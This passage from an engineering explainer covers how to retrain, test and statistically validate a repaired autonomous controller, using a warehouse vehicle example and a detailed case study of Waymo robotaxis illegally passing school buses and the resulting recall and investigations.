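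A penalty of this kind can also undo the repair. Suppose a policy uses one number θ as its braking distance for every load. The old value is 2.3 metres, and the value that best fits the new data is 3.0. Minimising (θ − 3.0)² + k(θ − 2.3)² gives θ = (3.0 + 2.3k) / (1 + k). With k = 1, the vehicle brakes at 2.65 metres, which is 5 centimetres more than a 900 kg load needs but 15 centimetres less than a 1,000 kg load needs. The policy can keep its old behaviour and learn the new one only if it can distinguish between the loads.

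In reinforcement learning, a policy's own actions determine which situations it trains on. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) that policies get worse in situations they don't reach early in retraining, even if they previously handled those situations well. Adding standard protections against forgetting raised the best score for a neural network in one setting of the game NetHack from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. A repair that makes a vehicle wait at the first crossing could therefore make it perform worse at every later crossing.

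The training method can also affect how much a controller forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that language models and a robot policy forgot less when retrained by reinforcement learning than when trained to imitate correct examples, at similar performance on the new task. They forgot more the further their choices moved from those of the original policy. This favours small repairs aimed at the right situations, and an explanation that correctly identifies the condition that led to the malfunction could help engineers keep the repair small.

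Retraining with the right data can still change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the fault. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that small details in the code of a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did. If the engineers update their training software between the original run and the repair, they may not be able to tell whether the new software or the new data altered the vehicle's behaviour. Retraining once with the new software and the old data would separate the two effects.

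## Checking that the repair worked

A repaired controller may still have the fault that caused the accident, even if it stops short of the forklift in a replay. Engineers therefore need a series of checks, starting with those that put nobody at risk.

1. Replay the original event with the repaired software, switching to a simulator once the vehicle departs from the recording.
2. Vary the event, for example by changing the load, the speed, the lighting and the type of obstacle.
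3. Test the cases that the explanation predicts should now succeed, including some that look nothing like the original event.
4. Rerun the old test set and examine every case that the old controller passed and the new one fails.
5. Release the software to a few vehicles, and to more only if those do well.
6. Watch for recurrence, counting the encounters as well as the failures.

### Three repairs that pass the replay

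Suppose the warehouse's engineers retrain the vehicle three times and get three controllers. Controller A brakes early, but only at the crossing where the accident happened. Controller B brakes 3 metres from any obstacle, whatever the load. Controller C brakes 20 centimetres earlier than the load requires.

| Test at 2 metres per second | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the accident with 900 kg | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |
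| 900 kg in a different aisle | Collision | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| Braking distance in that aisle with 700 kg and with 1,000 kg | 2.3 m for both | 3.0 m for both | 2.4 m and 3.0 m |
| Old test: empty vehicle turns off 2 metres before a pillar | Turns | Stops and blocks the aisle | Turns |

B is safe for every approved load, so an engineer who counted only collisions would accept it. But B still makes no allowance for weight, and as a result it stops the vehicle unnecessarily in the old test. If the explanation of the accident is right, a controller with a corrected process model should brake earlier as the load increases, and only C does.

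Comparing average scores on the old tests can hide this kind of damage. If the old controller passed 9,900 of 10,000 tests and the new one passes 9,920, the new one may have passed 80 tests that the old one failed and failed 60 that the old one passed. Those 60 could include the most dangerous situations in the set. The engineers should also keep some scenes out of the retraining to catch controllers like A.

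A staged release limits the harm if the repair is bad. While it is under way, the engineers can also compare vehicles running the old and new software in the same conditions. This gives better evidence than comparing this month with last month, when the warehouse may have been quieter.

### How many clean encounters are enough

If each encounter has the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

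(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a run that long with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. Even one failure would substantially increase the number of encounters needed.

| Failures in n encounters | Upper limit on the rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
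|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

Showing that a repair helped at all takes far less evidence. If the old controller failed in 1 of every 50 approaches with a heavy load, an unimproved controller would have only about a 5% chance of completing 150 such approaches without a failure.

The encounters have to be independent. Running one recording 30,000 times through a controller that always gives the same output for the same input counts as one test. Simulated encounters can differ from one another, but the limit calculated from them applies only to failures in the simulator, which may lack the condition that causes failures in the warehouse.

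The tests also have to include the conditions that caused the failure. If 1 trip in 100 carries more than 600 kg, then 30,000 ordinary trips include about 300 heavy ones, and completing them all without a failure shows only that the failure rate with heavy loads is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need three million ordinary trips or 30,000 heavy ones. A correct explanation can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, because the engineers know which encounters to concentrate on. But if glare had caused the collision, 30,000 heavy approaches in good light would not show whether the fault had been fixed.

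### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, several Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it.

According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, the fault came from a software release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. A long-standing feature made Waymo's cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up, so it moved on.

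In this account, a prediction was wrong and a priority rule turned it into an unsafe command. Waymo says it changed the priority so that staying put for a bus with active signals outranked getting out of the way. It also mentions other improvements around school buses, but not a correction to the predictions. That can be a sound choice, because the new priority should keep the car stationary even when a prediction is wrong.

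The first event that Waymo attributes to this fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rising rate of such events and identified the behaviour. The report doesn't explain how they found the cause. They could have compared the two software releases, replayed the events with one signal replaced, or read the logged estimates, so the case isn't evidence for or against explanation methods.

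On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release the repair outside the normal schedule. Waymo reports "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests. It installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

### Who noticed the violations

An incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September, brought the problem to the regulator's attention. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

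The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from its own bus cameras. Its drivers had reported no violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the cameras had recorded a series of them. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove on.

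Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place to resolve the issue. Installation continued until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without the repair. The district also asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it had a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). When Waymo announced the recall, it said that it believed the fix was sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

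By then, NHTSA had asked for much more evidence in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter of 3 December 2025. It requested details of every relevant test, simulation and design change, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the n in the calculation above. For each incident, Waymo had to supply video, the planned and predicted paths, and a brief explanation of the car's decision. If the video and paths didn't make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced it. These are mostly logged estimates of the kind investigators used in Tempe and San Francisco.

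### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 on a clear morning, an empty Waymo car met a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what followed.

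The Waymo car stopped first. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There were no collisions.

A replay of the September events would not have exposed this weakness, because a person's answer was part of the control loop. The obvious test is to rerun the January event with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car then stays where it is, a correct answer would have prevented the violation. The investigators would also want to know what the assistant could see, how long the images took to arrive, and whether the passing cars made the signals seem inactive. The preliminary report covers none of these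 points. Almost six weeks before the event, NHTSA had asked about the role of remote assistants and how Waymo changes their interface.

Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. Austin's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update, but the Austin figures are too small to confirm or refute this. The district recorded five more violations in about seven weeks. If schools were open for five of those weeks, the earlier rate would have produced seven or eight. Even with no improvement, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

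The NTSB opened an investigation that month. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that it could take 12 to 14 months, so a finding on the probable cause may not come before 2027. Waymo told CBS that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and did better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in Austin. Checking that comparison would require the number of encounters for both groups.

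### The regulator's second look

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA identified came after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. The document lists eight citations from Austin, which differs from the district's own count for reasons that remain unexplained. A query is a request for answers, not a finding that the repair failed, but it can lead to another recall.

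The "majority" of incidents could have come after the repair even if the repair greatly reduced their rate. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 21 in the second, the average would have fallen from 10 a month to fewer than 2. But NHTSA could also have counted far more than 21 in the second period, and the distance driven and the number of people checking for violations may have changed. Without the number of encounters in each period, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell whether the rate fell.

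Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If its cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week over 20 school weeks in that period, they would have had 60,000 encounters. With no citations, the citation rate would be below 1 in 20,000 at 95% confidence. The violation rate could be higher, because someone has to notice a violation and issue a citation. The 22 September event, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, never led to one.

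### Why a malfunction can return

As with the closed freeway lanes, a recurring malfunction doesn't by itself show what was wrong with the repair. Engineers could tell the possible reasons apart if they had the logs and both versions of the software.

| Reason for the recurrence | What the engineers would find |
|---|---|
| Wrong explanation | In the original events, correcting the estimate that the car was blocking the bus doesn't keep it stationary |
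| One cause of several | The original events stay repaired, and the later ones occur without that estimate |
| Poor remedy | The later events contain the same estimate, and the car still moves off |

Judging by the public record, there were probably several causes. In January, the car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer, which is not the fault Waymo described in its recall. The Atlanta incident may have had yet another cause. A Waymo spokesperson said the flashing lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported that Waymo also collected data with the Austin district on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests it was looking into how well its cars recognised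 the signals.

We can't tell from these events what caused the majority that NHTSA counted. Even in January, the old estimate could have contributed, since the NTSB's account doesn't include the car's internal estimates. The remedy may also be poor, because the new priority rule can work only if the software detects that the bus's signals are active. A car that failed to detect them might still move aside for the bus.

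There is less reason to think that Waymo's explanation was entirely wrong, but it may not account for every violation. FOX 7 Austin reported that the district had videos of violations since the first week of classes in August. If any of them came before the August release was widely deployed in mid-September, that release is unlikely to explain them. But the first week of classes may only be when the district began counting.

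### Updating the hazard analysis, the limits and the instructions

After a repair, the engineers should add what they have learned to the hazard analysis. In the method of the *STPA Handbook*, analysts list commands that are unsafe in some situations, then work out how the controller could come to give them. Here the unsafe command is to drive on while a school bus's signals are active. The analysis should now include the cases where the car calculates that it is blocking the bus, where it can't see the signals from its angle, and where it receives a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Each case needs its own safeguard and test, since the priority rule protected against only one of them.

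The engineers should also write down the assumptions behind each safeguard and how they will notice if one fails. Suppose the cars meet 3,000 stopped buses a week and ask a human assistant about a tenth of them. Assistants who are right 99.9% of the time would still give a wrong answer about once every three weeks, so an analysis that assumes they are always right would miss a regular source of violations. The warehouse safeguard assumes that no load is heavier than those in the training simulator. A weight sensor could check this before each trip.

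The declared limits should match what the engineers have tested. If the warehouse's owner cut the approved load to 600 kg during the repair, he can restore 1,000 kg once the vehicle has passed enough tests at that weight. Tests on a dry floor don't justify approving the same load on a wet one. Waymo narrowed its limits after the freeway incidents, but it didn't do so in Austin for the hours when school buses were running, so it relied on the repair there while evidence that the repair worked was still coming in.

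Operators need new instructions because their process models may be out of date. Warehouse workers may have learned to expect the vehicle to brake about 2 metres away. After the repair, it brakes at 3 metres with a 1,000 kg load, and a worker might conclude that it has detected her and will wait. A technician who doesn't know about the change might report the early braking as a fault and restore the old software.

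The school-bus recall remedy was software, but the January event also involved a remote assistant's view of the street. Instructions for assistants could explain that answering "No" may let the car proceed, that other drivers passing the bus doesn't show its signals are off, and that an assistant who can't see the stop arms should keep the car waiting. Waymo could test the assistants by mixing recordings of buses with known signals into their ordinary work. By the 3/n rule, 300 correct answers in a row would put the error rate below 1%, which could still mean up to three wrong answers a week at 300 questions a week.
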